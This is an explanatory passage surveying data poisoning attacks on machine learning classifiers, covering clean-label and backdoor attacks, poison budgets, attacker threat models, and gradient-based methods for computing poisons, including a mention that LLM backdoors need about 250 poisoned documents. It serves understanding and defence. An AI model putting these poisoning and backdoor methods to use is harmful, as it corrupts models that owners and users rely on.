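# Poisoning Attacks That Perturb Training Inputs, and What the Attacker Must Know

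## What does it mean to poison a model through its training inputs?

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters or adds training examples so that a machine learning model trained on them behaves wrongly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and lists an attack on spam filters from 2008. Later research focused mainly on image classifiers, which need more pictures than anyone can check by hand and whose makers often collect those pictures from the open web. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than any other attack on their machine learning systems.

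### A classifier and its boundary

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is a search for parameter values that lower the training loss, which measures how badly the classifier's outputs fit the labels on the training examples. The training program repeatedly computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

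In a toy example, the inputs are single numbers and the classifier has two parameters, a centre for class A and a centre for class B. It assigns any number to the class with the nearer centre. The training loss is the sum of squared distances between each training number and its class's centre, so it is smallest when each centre is the mean of its class. Suppose class A contains 0, 1 and 2 and class B contains 8, 9 and 10. The means are 1 and 9, and the decision boundary, where the answer switches from A to B, is halfway between them at 5. The classifier therefore assigns 4.7, which is just below the boundary, to A.

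Now suppose an attacker wants 4.7 classed as B but cannot change 4.7 itself. The attacker changes the training number 8 to 5 and leaves its label as B. With B's centre still at 9, the loss is no longer at its minimum. The gradient for that centre is 2 × (4 + 0 − 1) = 6, so training moves the centre down to 8, the mean of 5, 9 and 10. The boundary falls to 4.5, and 4.7 is now classed as B. The model still classifies all six original numbers correctly, so testing it on them would not reveal the attack.

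*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) describes attacks on a real learner of roughly this kind, a detector that summarises its training data by a mean. In tests on web traffic with 20 classes of attack, the poisoner had to overwrite at most 35 percent of the initial number of training points.

A neural network computes its answer in layers. The numbers that come out of the second-to-last layer are the input's features, and the space of all such numbers is the feature space. The final layer is a linear classifier on that space, with flat boundaries, and the layers before it are the feature extractor. The toy picture carries over if each number in it is read as a position in feature space, except that the attacker edits pixels and can move the features only indirectly. This helps the attacker because a small change to an image can produce a large change in its features,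 as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. A picture that looks untouched to a person may therefore give the final layer quite different features.

### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

The number 4.7 in the example is a target input, the test input that the attacker wants misclassified and does not modify. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead alters the test input until an already trained model misclassifies it. This requires control over the test input, which an attacker may not have. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants an organisation's spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot rewrite the competitor's messages, but can send emails to people in the organisation and wait for some of those emails to enter the filter's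 training set.

Backdoor attacks need access to both the training data and the test inputs. The attacker adds a pattern, the trigger, to some training examples and later adds the same pattern to any test input the model should get wrong. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, the experimenters put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training images outside one chosen class and relabelled them as that class. They then put the square on test images to see whether the model would assign them to the same class. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) note in *Witches' Brew* that a backdoor attacker need not know the targets before training starts, whereas an attacker who only poisons the training data must choose them by then.

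### Clean labels and the two budgets

An attacker who controls the labels can easily change one prediction by adding the target input to the training set with the wrong label, because a network flexible enough to fit all its training data will learn the error. For that reason, most research on attacks against single predictions studies clean-label attacks, in which the attacker changes training inputs but each keeps a label that a human would still accept. The attacker perturbs a correctly labelled training image, called the base input, to make a poison. The base input usually belongs to the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. For example, an attacker who wants one particular dog classified as a cat perturbs pictures of cats.

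In clean-label poisoning, as NIST defines it, the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. The poisoned examples may still look wrong for their labels. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created several attacks that their inventors had presented as clean-label, and found that one turned a cat into an unrecognisable image and another produced an extremely noisy airplane. The toy example has the same weakness, since a 5 labelled B sits exactly on the old boundary and a careful labeller might well question it.

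Hence the limit on perturbation size, the largest change allowed to any one input. For images, researchers usually cap the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation size of 8 lets every value in the image move by up to 8 steps, and Schwarzschild and colleagues made this the standard in their benchmark. The other limit is the poison budget, the number or share of training examples that the attacker may alter or add. Geiping and colleagues usually allow less than 1 percent of the training set and a perturbation size of at most 16. (Notation varies. The Greek letter epsilon normally stands for perturbation size, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, use it for the poison budget.)

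An attacker can make smaller changes by changing more points. Suppose the attacker moves every B number down by 1, to 7, 8 and 9, instead of moving only the 8 down to 5. The mean is again 8, the boundary is again 4.5, and 4.7 is again a B, but no single number looks out of place. If the three B numbers move down by a total of *s*, their mean falls by *s*/3 and the boundary by *s*/6, so downward moves totalling more than 1.8 push the boundary below 4.7.

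Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, proved a similar rule for a linear classifier on one-dimensional data with two classes. Moving a fraction of one class by a large amount has the same effect as moving the whole class by that fraction of the amount, so shifting a tenth of the points by 10 is equivalent to shifting all of them by 1. They found this direct analysis intractable for non-linear models, and for neural networks the trade-off between the fraction of points moved and the size of the shift has to be measured.

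A poison budget, which most papers give as a percentage, means little without the size of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the percentage at 1 and varied the size of the training set. The attacks' success rates changed with no consistent trend, and two of the attacks swapped rank. For backdoors in large language models, success seems to depend on the absolute number of poisoned documents. Anthropic, quoted in ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, reports that success stayed constant across model sizes even though the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of the larger models' data. A joint study with the Alan Turing Institute and the AI Security Institute found that no more than 250 were needed. That finding concerns triggers in text and may not hold for perturbed images.

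### What the attacker is after

An attack on 4.7 alone is targeted, meaning it changes the prediction on chosen inputs and leaves overall accuracy intact. Xu and colleagues count such an attack as successful only if the model gives the target the specific class that the attacker wanted, which is a stricter test than misclassification. Geiping and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a luggage security system to classify one bag as safe. People look over the slightly altered training images and label them correctly, and the trained system scores normally on its validation data, so nothing seems wrong until that bag arrives.

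An availability attack, also called an indiscriminate attack, aims to lower accuracy on test inputs in general. The spam filter attack of 2008 was one. It added spam full of words common in legitimate mail to the training data, so the retrained filter began to block legitimate mail too. NIST observes that ordinary monitoring of accuracy usually reveals such attacks.

They also tend to require more from the attacker, as the toy case suggests. To misclassify even the 2 in class A, the attacker must move the boundary below 2, which takes downward moves totalling more than 18, ten times what the 4.7 required. By the same arithmetic, a target deep inside class A is harder to misclassify than one near the boundary, because it needs a far larger shift. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where test images that an unpoisoned model classifies correctly throughout its training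 are harder to attack by poisoning than images whose predicted class changes during training.

### Three ways to train the victim

The victim model is the one someone trains on the poisoned data, and how they train it affects the attacker's chances as much as either budget does.

A model with a frozen feature extractor is the easiest to poison. Its owner downloads a network already trained on other data, keeps all its layers fixed, and trains only a new final layer for the task. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) calls this linear probing. Poisons cannot alter the features, so an attacker with a copy of the extractor can compute exactly where each poison will land in feature space, and only has to move the final layer's decision boundary. The toy example uses this setup.

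The owner may instead fine-tune all layers of the downloaded network on the new data. The features then shift during training, and a poison may drift back among the ordinary members of its class before it has moved the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues observed this when they attacked a small image network with one poison. Full fine-tuning does not make a model safe, however. *Checkerboard* (2026) fine-tuned every parameter of three modern pretrained networks on data containing a backdoor, and the networks then assigned 79 to 85 percent of test images with the trigger to the attacker's class. The attacker there could also alter the test images, which an attacker who only poisons training data cannot do.

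A network trained from scratch starts with random parameters and learns its features from the poisoned data, so the attacker has to design perturbations for a feature space that does not exist yet.

The gap in success rates between these settings can be very large. Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark includes an attack named Bullseye Polytope, which places several poisons so that their features average to those of the target. On small colour images, it succeeded in 85 percent of trials against a frozen feature extractor known to the attacker, but in only 2.33 percent against networks trained from scratch. The comparison is imperfect because the second figure averages over three network designs, two of which the attacker had not seen, and because the two training sets differed in size, although poisons made up 1 percent of each. Even so, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing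 the training setting.

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, argue that reusing pretrained networks is fast becoming the normal case, because few can afford to train large models from scratch, and that poisoning works best in this case. But linear probing, which keeps the pretrained feature extractor frozen, gave the lowest validation score of all the strategies compared in the medical imaging review. This gives model owners a reason to retrain more layers.

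The terminology here can mislead. Cinà and colleagues use "fine-tuning" to mean training a new classifier on top of a frozen feature extractor. Shafahi and colleagues use "end-to-end training" to mean fine-tuning all layers from pretrained weights, not training from scratch.

### The two-level problem

All these attacks share one mathematical form. The attacker chooses changes to the training inputs; the victim's owner then trains on the changed inputs, in good faith, by minimising the training loss; and the attacker wants the model that comes out of this to make a particular error. One minimisation sits inside another, and mathematicians call such a problem bilevel. In the version for a single target that Geiping and colleagues use, with slightly simplified symbols, it reads:

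$$\min_{\Delta}\; \ell\big(f(x_t;\theta(\Delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the classifier, θ its parameters, *x*ₜ the target input, and *y*ₐᵈᵥ the wrong class the attacker wants the target to receive. Each of the *N* training inputs *x*ᵢ is changed by Δᵢ but keeps its label *y*ᵢ. The loss ℓ is small when the classifier's output agrees with the given class. The right-hand part is ordinary training on the altered data, and the left-hand part, the adversarial loss, measures how readily the resulting model gives the target the wrong class. The two budgets limit Δ so that no Δᵢ exceeds the perturbation size and only a permitted number of them are nonzero.

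For an availability attack, the left-hand part changes so that the attacker maximises the trained model's loss on a whole set of clean inputs. The training problem on the right stays the same.

The changes Δ affect the adversarial loss only through θ(Δ), the outcome of training. In the toy example, that outcome is a mean, so one can write the new boundary down directly. There is no such formula for a neural network. To find the exact effect of one candidate set of changes, the attacker would have to train the network again. To improve those changes by following the gradient, the attacker would have to trace their effect back through every step of training, which Geiping and colleagues call intractable for deep networks. Practical attacks therefore replace the full training problem with something that takes less computation, such as a feature extractor that the attacker treats as fixed, or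 a simulation of only a few training steps.

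## How are attackers classified by what they can see and change?

To write out the two-level problem in full, an attacker needs the victim's training inputs *x*ᵢ and their labels, the network *f*, the loss, the target input *x*ₜ and some idea of how the owner will search for θ. The solution is useful only if the attacker can make the changes Δ that it calls for. Few real attackers would have all this knowledge and access, so security researchers start by describing what an attacker wants, knows and can do. This description, called a threat model, is needed to interpret an attack's success rate.

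### Goal, knowledge and capability

The usual classification of threat models grew out of work on intrusion detection. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) considers a system that learns to tell hostile network traffic from normal traffic, and classifies attacks on it along three axes. Influence is whether the attacker alters the training data or only probes the finished model. Specificity ranges from attacks on a single chosen input to attacks on any input at all. Security violation distinguishes integrity attacks, which get hostile traffic past the detector, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the detector becomes useless.

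*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the eight combinations with a spam filter. In one example, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless mail containing "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two apart, so after training on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it may let the advertisement through. This is poisoning with an integrity violation, and it is targeted if the spammer wants to get one particular message through.

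None of the three axes covers what the attacker knows. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, which they described as standard security practice. In 2010 they added that the attacker often has partial or complete information about the training set, for instance from eavesdropping on the network while the learner collects its data. They accepted that this might overestimate the attacker, and preferred that to underestimating it. This makes sense for someone building a detector, since a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker also holds against an ignorant one with the same powers. But it gives no way to measure how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker knows less, and Barreno and colleagues had pointed out in 2006 that the difference can be large. An attacker who knows the algorithm may need only a few probes to map a decision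 boundary, while one who doesn't know the boundary's type may need a number proportional to the size of the input space.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, gave knowledge a place of its own beside the attacker's goal and capability. They split it into four components: the training data 𝒟, the attributes 𝒳 that describe each input, the learning algorithm ℳ together with its loss, and the trained parameters *w*. A hat marks a component that the attacker has to estimate, which gives three standard cases:

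$$\underbrace{(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{X},\mathcal{M},w)}_{\text{perfect knowledge}}\qquad\underbrace{(\hat{\mathcal{D}},\mathcal{X},\mathcal{M},\hat{w})}_{\text{surrogate data}}\qquad\underbrace{(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{X},\hat{\mathcal{M}},\hat{w})}_{\text{surrogate learner}}$$

In the middle case the attacker knows the algorithm but not the training set, and collects similar data from elsewhere. The parameters also have a hat, because the attacker cannot reproduce them without the real data. In the case on the right the attacker has the data, perhaps because it is public, but must guess the algorithm. Muñoz-González and colleagues also include here an attacker who knows the algorithm but cannot solve the optimisation problem against it, and so computes poisons on a simpler model. The notation therefore does not distinguish an attacker who lacks knowledge of the algorithm from one who lacks the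 computing power or mathematics to attack it directly.

Perfect knowledge is the worst case, and it gives an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) already used it this way to study attacks on support vector machines, which are classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The attacker in the paper knows the learner's training data. The paper calls this assumption generally unrealistic and suggests a surrogate training set from the same distribution as the practical alternative.

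The framework's account of the attacker's goal also gained a distinction that Barreno and colleagues did not need because they analysed only two-class problems. With ten classes, an error-specific attack might aim to have a dog classified as a cat, while an error-generic attack would aim to have it classified as anything other than a dog. Some authors call error-specific attacks "targeted", and Muñoz-González and colleagues warn against confusing these with attacks on chosen inputs.

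An attacker's capability covers which data they can influence and what constraints apply to their changes. For example, someone who edits a malicious program to evade a detector must keep the program working. Poisoners normally cannot set labels, but sometimes even an outsider can. PDFRate, an online tool that checks PDF files for malware, let users confirm or reject its classifications, so a malicious user could have submitted wrong labels.

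### Test inputs, transfer and queries

Cinà and colleagues used this framework to sort about 45 attacks on image classifiers and found that it left out one kind of attacker knowledge. Some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance the specific test inputs that the model should misclassify, and earlier papers had not listed this. Poisons computed for one photograph of a dog, for example, are not expected to work on other dogs. An attacker who wants one particular bag to pass a luggage scanner therefore presumably needs an image of that bag before the scanner's owner trains the model, and getting one may be harder than finding out which network the owner uses.

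Cinà and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has complete knowledge of the system, and divide black-box attacks into two groups. In a transfer attack, the attacker collects data like the victim's, trains a surrogate for the victim model on it, and computes a white-box attack against the surrogate. The attacker then plants the resulting poisons in the victim's data. The attack transfers if those poisons also work on the victim model. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the victim model and uses its predictions to refine the attack.

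Transfer attacks are only loosely "black-box", as Cinà and colleagues note, because the attacker is assumed to know something about the training data or the model. Most black-box poisoning attacks have nonetheless been transfer attacks. Queries help a poisoner less than they help someone who alters test inputs, because a query shows how the current model behaves, but a poison takes effect only when the owner retrains the model. The attacker may therefore wait a long time to learn whether it worked.

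Their survey also covers a far more powerful attacker, a contractor who trains the model on the victim's behalf. The contractor controls the whole training run, but the customer can still test the finished model on a separate dataset. That test would expose an attack that ruins accuracy, so Cinà and colleagues consider such an attack infeasible in this setting. They mention one way around the test, an attack of their own that slows the model's answers without reducing its accuracy.

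The survey is less helpful on poison budgets because the lowest of its three bands covers everything up to 10 percent of the training set. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small colour training images, an attacker who alters one image falls in the same band as one who alters 5,000.

### What the attacker can read and what the attacker can write

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, objected that researchers used "black-box" for different kinds of attackers. In one paper on evasion it meant someone who knew every attribute the model used, and in another it meant someone who had only the raw inputs. Neither definition fit commercial practice. A malware detector may have a publicly known architecture but private training data, and it may use both attributes that anyone can compute, such as a program's system calls, and attributes that the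 company keeps secret, such as reputation scores.

They proposed four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- Features: the set of attributes of an input that the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: the learning algorithm that the attacker uses to compute poisons, which may be the victim's or a substitute.
- Instances: the labelled training examples that the attacker holds.
- Leverage: the set of attributes that the attacker can modify.

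"Feature" here means an attribute of the input, such as a pixel or a permission that an app requests, not a position in feature space.

In several of the systems that Suciu and colleagues studied, what an attacker can read differs from what they can change. One system predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, using Twitter posts and vulnerability databases. An attacker can write tweets but cannot edit the databases. Another system detects malicious Android apps using 545,333 attributes. There, the limited attacker could change only the attributes that come from the app's manifest file, about 40 percent of the total. The distinction matters less for images because anyone who can edit an image can normally see and alter every pixel, although Suciu and colleagues mention watermarks as a case where some pixels might be off limits. Attackers who poison images therefore differ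 mainly on the algorithm and instance dimensions.

Suciu and colleagues audited nine published attacks, some on training data and some on test inputs or on the model itself. For each dimension, they checked whether the paper stated a limit on the attacker and whether it tested the attack along that dimension. An attack with no stated limit rests on an implicit assumption. Eight of the nine papers stated what the attacker knew about the algorithm, and seven tested it. Only five stated which attributes the attacker could read, and two tested that. Four stated which attributes the attacker could modify, and three tested that. Researchers had mostly examined knowledge of the algorithm, which is the easiest dimension to vary in a laboratory because swapping one network for another takes a line of code.

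The answers still depend on the auditor's judgement. Suciu and colleagues marked the training data as irrelevant to the 2012 attack on support vector machines, reasoning that the attacker already knows the model. But the attack's inventors singled out knowledge of the training data as an unrealistic assumption.

FAIL also has no separate dimension for access to the victim model's outputs. The audit of a model-stealing attack lists the attacker's queries under instances. FAIL treats the number of poisons as a budget constraint outside its four dimensions and assumes the attacker can always read the target input. It is useful because it makes experimenters remove the attacker's knowledge one piece at a time. When Suciu and colleagues did this with their own attack, StingRay, its success did not always fall as the attacker's knowledge shrank, contrary to what a single scale from black-box to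 white-box would suggest.

### The categories in the NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), is meant to give people who write standards and manage risk a common vocabulary. It divides poisoning into four main categories: availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's parameters directly, for example by sending false updates to a model that many participants train together.

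NIST gives each attack category an identifier. Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) falls under availability violations, while targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) and clean-label backdoors (NISTAML.021) fall under integrity violations. Clean-label poisoning (NISTAML.012) appears under both. Model poisoning has three identifiers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain.

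The categories overlap because some name the harm and others name the method. Poison Frogs, by Shafahi and colleagues, is a clean-label attack on a single input, so both .012 and .024 describe it. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under targeted poisoning and use the clean-label heading mainly for attacks on availability. The overlap is a minor nuisance for readers who report incidents or look up defences, and the taxonomy serves them well because it lists known countermeasures after each category. But the identifier does not indicate how many examples the attacker changed, how much the attacker changed them, or what the attacker knew.

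Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers separately by capability and knowledge. They list six capabilities: control of training data, the model, test data and source code, query access to the model, and "label limit", which is actually a restriction on the attacker. They also define three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Gray-box covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows a model and its parameters but not its training data.

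### One label, several attackers

That example describes Poison Frogs. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. They defend the assumption about the model by pointing out that many organisations reuse the same few well-known networks as feature extractors. In their experiments with a frozen extractor, they took the base inputs from the test set rather than the training set. The attack is therefore gray-box by the NIST definitions.

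Other researchers classify Poison Frogs differently. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes it as white-box, with complete knowledge of the victim model, to contrast it with poisons that transfer to unknown models. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture, the parameters and the training dataset, and cites Poison Frogs as an instance. But its example of a gray-box attacker, someone with access to a pretrained model but not to the fine-tuning data, fairly describes the attacker in Poison Frogs.

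StingRay has also been classified in different ways. Zhu groups it with Poison Frogs as a white-box attack, but Suciu and colleagues state that it needs neither white-box access nor queries, and they tested it both with surrogate models and with full knowledge. Sources also differ on transfer attacks as a group. Cinà and colleagues count them as black-box, whereas Vassilev and colleagues present transfer as the most popular method in the gray-box setting, at least for attacks on availability.

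*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) uses "white-box" for an attacker at the far end of the scale, who knows the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters, the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the value of every parameter at every training step. This attacker could even change the aim of the attack during training. Nobody has this much knowledge in practice, but the assumption is reasonable here because the goal is to prove limits on what poisoning can do to small models, and a limit that holds for an all-knowing attacker also holds for anyone who knows less.

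Their other assumptions cannot be justified the same way. The guarantee applies only to attackers who change at most *n* training examples, either within a fixed perturbation size or without a size limit. It also applies to only one random seed, meaning one set of starting parameters and one ordering of the data. For an attack, assuming total knowledge weakens the result. An attacker who succeeds with total knowledge shows that harm is possible, but a less informed attacker may still fail.

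Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, claim a "very weak threat model". Their attacker knows nothing about the model or its training data, and adds only 5 to about 50 examples to a set of roughly 600,000 face images. They argue that an insider on the data collection team could easily do this. The attacker is weak in knowledge and poison budget, but can choose the labels of the added images and later trigger the backdoor by appearing on camera in, say, a particular pair of reading glasses. Shafahi and colleagues' attacker can neither choose labels nor use a trigger at test time.

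The table lists these attackers, with two more for comparison. In BadNets, a 2017 backdoor attack by Gu and colleagues, the attacker trains the model for the victim. Label flipping, in its simplest form, means adding examples with wrong labels. A dash means the column does not apply, and "not needed" means the attack does not use the victim model's outputs because the attacker already knows enough.

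| Attack | Sees weights | Sees architecture | Sees training data | Sees target input | Sees outputs | Number of examples changed | Size of change | Changes labels | Changes test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine attack (2012) | yes | yes | yes | – | not needed | a small number | any attribute | yes | no |
| BadNets (2017) | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | a subset | small patch | yes | yes |
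| Simple label flipping | no | no | no | – | no | may need a large share | none | yes | no |
| Chen and colleagues | no | no | no | attacker's own images | no | 5, or about 50 | pattern that is hard to notice | yes | yes |
| Poison Frogs (Shafahi and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | yes | not needed | 1, or about 50 if all layers train | held down by a penalty, or at most 2 of 255 | no | no |
| StingRay (Suciu and colleagues) | yes, or a surrogate's | yes, or a substitute | all, part or none | yes | no | 16 on average for images | held down by a distance limit | no | no |
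| Attacker in Sosnin and colleagues | at every training step | yes | yes, and its order | yes | not needed | up to *n* | up to a set size, or unlimited | optional | only for backdoors |

Neither Chen and colleagues' attacker nor the one in Poison Frogs is simply weaker than the other. Chen and colleagues' attacker could be an employee who adds labelled photographs to a company's dataset without having seen the model. The attacker in Poison Frogs could be a stranger who posts pictures online for a scraper to collect and correctly guesses which public neural network the victim will download. A company that vets its staff but trains on scraped images has more reason to worry about the stranger.

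The "Weights" column has a clear meaning when the victim keeps a downloaded feature extractor frozen. Even then, the attacker knows only the extractor's weights, because the final layer does not exist until the victim trains it. When the victim trains from scratch, there are no finished weights when the attacker makes the poisons, so the attacker can know at most the architecture, the training settings and the data. *MetaPoison* (2020) presents the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch.

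The sizes of change are not measured in a common unit either. Anyone can check a cap of 2 on the change to each pixel value. The penalty in Poison Frogs discourages moving the poison far from its base input but sets no firm limit, and whether a change is "hard to notice" depends on who is looking.

Some attacker powers have no column at all, such as deciding which images the network trains on together. StingRay used only 16 poisons, but Suciu and colleagues delivered them by updating an already trained network with batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or all 32 were poisons. Shafahi and colleagues objected that the attack needs poisons to fill at least 12.5 percent of every batch, which they thought might be unrealistic, and put their own budget at under 0.1 percent. Suciu and colleagues maintain that the attacker needs control of only some of the batches. On either account, the attack requires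 control over batches that someone who only leaves pictures on the web does not have.

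## How does an attacker calculate the effect of changing a training input?

An attacker who knows the victim's data and training procedure still has to decide which way to change each pixel. This was easy in the toy example with two class centres, where moving any B number by 1 moved the boundary by 1/6. For an ordinary classifier, the attacker similarly needs to know how fast the trained parameters change as one training input changes. When training ends at the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, calculus gives this rate exactly.

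### The implicit gradient

Let *x* be the training input that the attacker can alter, and hold the rest of the training set fixed. Write *L*(*x*, θ) for the training loss and θ̂(*x*) for the parameters that minimise it. The loss is flat at its minimum, so its gradient with respect to the parameters is zero there:

$$\nabla_\theta L\big(x,\hat\theta(x)\big)=0$$

This is true whatever value *x* takes, so the gradient must stay at zero as *x* moves. Moving *x* changes the gradient directly, at a rate called the mixed derivative, ∇ₓ∇_θ*L*. It also shifts the parameters, and this changes the gradient at a rate given by the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. The two changes have to cancel:

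$$\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L+H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx}=0\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dx}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$$

The parameters therefore move by minus the inverse Hessian times the mixed derivative. If *A* is the adversarial loss, the chain rule then tells the attacker how *A* responds to the training input:

$$\frac{dA}{dx}=-\,\nabla_\theta A^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$$

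The attacker can compute this implicit gradient without a formula for θ̂, as long as the loss is twice differentiable and *H* is invertible.

For example, least squares fits the one-parameter model *y* = θ*x* to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) exactly, with θ = 1. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and *x* now stands for the second input, the gradient with respect to θ is (θ − 1) + *x*(θ*x* − 2). At θ = 1 and *x* = 2, the derivative of this gradient with respect to θ, the Hessian, is 1 + *x*² = 5. Its derivative with respect to *x*, the mixed derivative, is 2θ*x* − 2 = 2. The slope of the fitted θ with respect to *x* is minus the mixed derivative divided by the Hessian, or −2/5 = −0.4. If the attacker moves the second input from 2 to 2.1 and leaves its label alone, θ should fall to 0.960. Refitting gives 5.2/5.41, or about 0.961.

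The prediction becomes less accurate the further the input moves. For a move from 2 to 3, the predicted θ is 0.6 but the refitted value is 0.7, because the slope changes along the way (at 2.1 it is already −0.377). Attackers therefore take a small step, retrain, recompute the gradient and step again.

### Support vector machines

Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov used this calculation in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A trained support vector machine divides its training points into those exactly on the edge of the margin, those inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and correctly classified points outside the margin, which have no effect on the solution. If the attacker moves one poison point slightly enough that every point stays in its group, the solution changes smoothly, and the attacker can differentiate the conditions that define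 it as above. The matrix to invert has only one row for each point on the margin's edge, plus one more.

The attacker starts by copying a point from one class and giving it the other class's label. The algorithm adds this point to the training set, refits the machine, and computes the gradient of the loss on a validation set that stands in for future test data. It then moves the point a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats until the increase falls below a threshold. The steps must be small because a large one could push some training point into a different group, where the equations no longer hold. A badly chosen starting point can end up outside the margin, where it has no influence and the search stalls.

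The method also works when the machine's boundary is curved. Such a machine compares inputs using a similarity function called a kernel. The attacker needs only the kernel's derivatives, so the search can run directly on pixels.

The attack needs perfect knowledge and control over the poison's label. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov named the second requirement as an important practical limitation, since a spam filter's users, for example, label their own mail. They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using pairs such as 7 against 1 and only 100 training images. In the runs they illustrate, one added image raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. Part of that rise came from the wrong label alone, but the optimised poison did much more damage than the mislabelled image it started from. The results varied considerably between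 runs, which they attributed to the small samples. The poison was also easy to see, as when the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until the digit began to resemble a 1.

### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) derives the same gradient using influence functions, which statisticians had used since the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model changes when one observation is given slightly more weight. Koh and Liang wanted to find the training examples responsible for a prediction, and they extended the method to estimate the effect of changing an example's contents. For a small change to an image, this gives the implicit gradient, and they describe the resulting attack as mathematically equivalent to the one on support vector machines.

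Koh and Liang made the calculation much faster. With *n* training examples and *p* parameters, building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of *np*² + *p*³ operations. They instead compute one vector, the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the target's loss, using an iterative method that only multiplies the Hessian by vectors and never builds it. For one training example, each multiplication takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The same vector works for every training image, so an attacker can quickly compare which images would do the most harm if altered.

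In their experiment, Koh and Liang started with Inception v3, an image network trained on other data, and trained only its top layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. For each target, they ran 100 rounds of changing a training image slightly in the direction that raised the target's loss and then retraining the top layer. The image kept its correct label. This procedure needs the network's weights, the other training images and the target, so the attacker is close to the perfect-knowledge case.

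The unpoisoned model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each of those 591 separately, with its own poisoned training set. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 335 of them, or 57 percent. Altering two flipped 77 percent, and altering ten flipped all but one. They also used one altered image against 30 photographs of the same dog at once and flipped the predictions on 16. That image contained both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image. Training examples with a high loss have more influence, so an ambiguous photograph is a good one to alter.

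Freezing the network helps to explain these numbers. When only the top layer is trained, the model is a logistic regression with a bowl-shaped loss, so the conditions for the implicit gradient hold. The frozen layers also amplified the change. The poisons moved by less than 1 percent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about that full distance when measured in feature space. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data, because it pushes an example in a direction in which the other examples vary little.

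The small size of the perturbations limits the attack's practical threat. Koh and Liang required every altered image to have the same 8-bit representation as the original, so each pixel value moved by less than one step on the 0–255 scale. The changes were invisible, but an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store them. An attacker would have to deliver pixel values at higher precision, which someone who posts pictures online cannot do.

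### Retracing the training run

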